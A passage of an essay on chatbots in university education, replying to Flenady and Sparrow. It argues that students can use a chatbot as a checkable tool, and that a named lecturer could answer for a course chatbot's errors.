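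The best reply to Flenady and Sparrow is to drop the word "partner" and defend the chatbot as a tool. A student doesn't have to take responsibility for everything a chatbot could produce, only for uses where they can check the result. A programming student can run the code against tests that the lecturer wrote. A student who asks for comments on a draft knows what they meant to say, so they can tell whether a comment is based on a misunderstanding. Asking for an explanation of an unfamiliar theory is riskier, but the lecturer could supply a reliable text to compare it with.

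Students also often have no other help available when they turn to a chatbot. Open Forum's *How students use – and abuse – AI* (2025) reports on a survey of 6,960 students at four Australian universities, nearly half of whom used generative AI for feedback. The article describes a student who is stuck when no tutor is available, or worried about looking silly. Flenady and Sparrow's argument about lost relationships has much less force against a student getting feedback from a chatbot at midnight than against a university that cuts its tutorials. They concede that the evidence on whether AI raises or lowers students' engagement is mixed.

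Their worry about replacement is still relevant. In 2026 Macquarie University had to deny that its chatbot was replacing teaching, according to Information Age's *Macquarie Uni denies swapping in-person classes with AI*. A university that provides a course chatbot could meet part of the objection by naming a lecturer who is responsible for its mistakes, corrects them for the whole class and doesn't penalise students who relied on them. Students could then ask the lecturer about any claim they doubted, though the chatbot itself still couldn't defend it.
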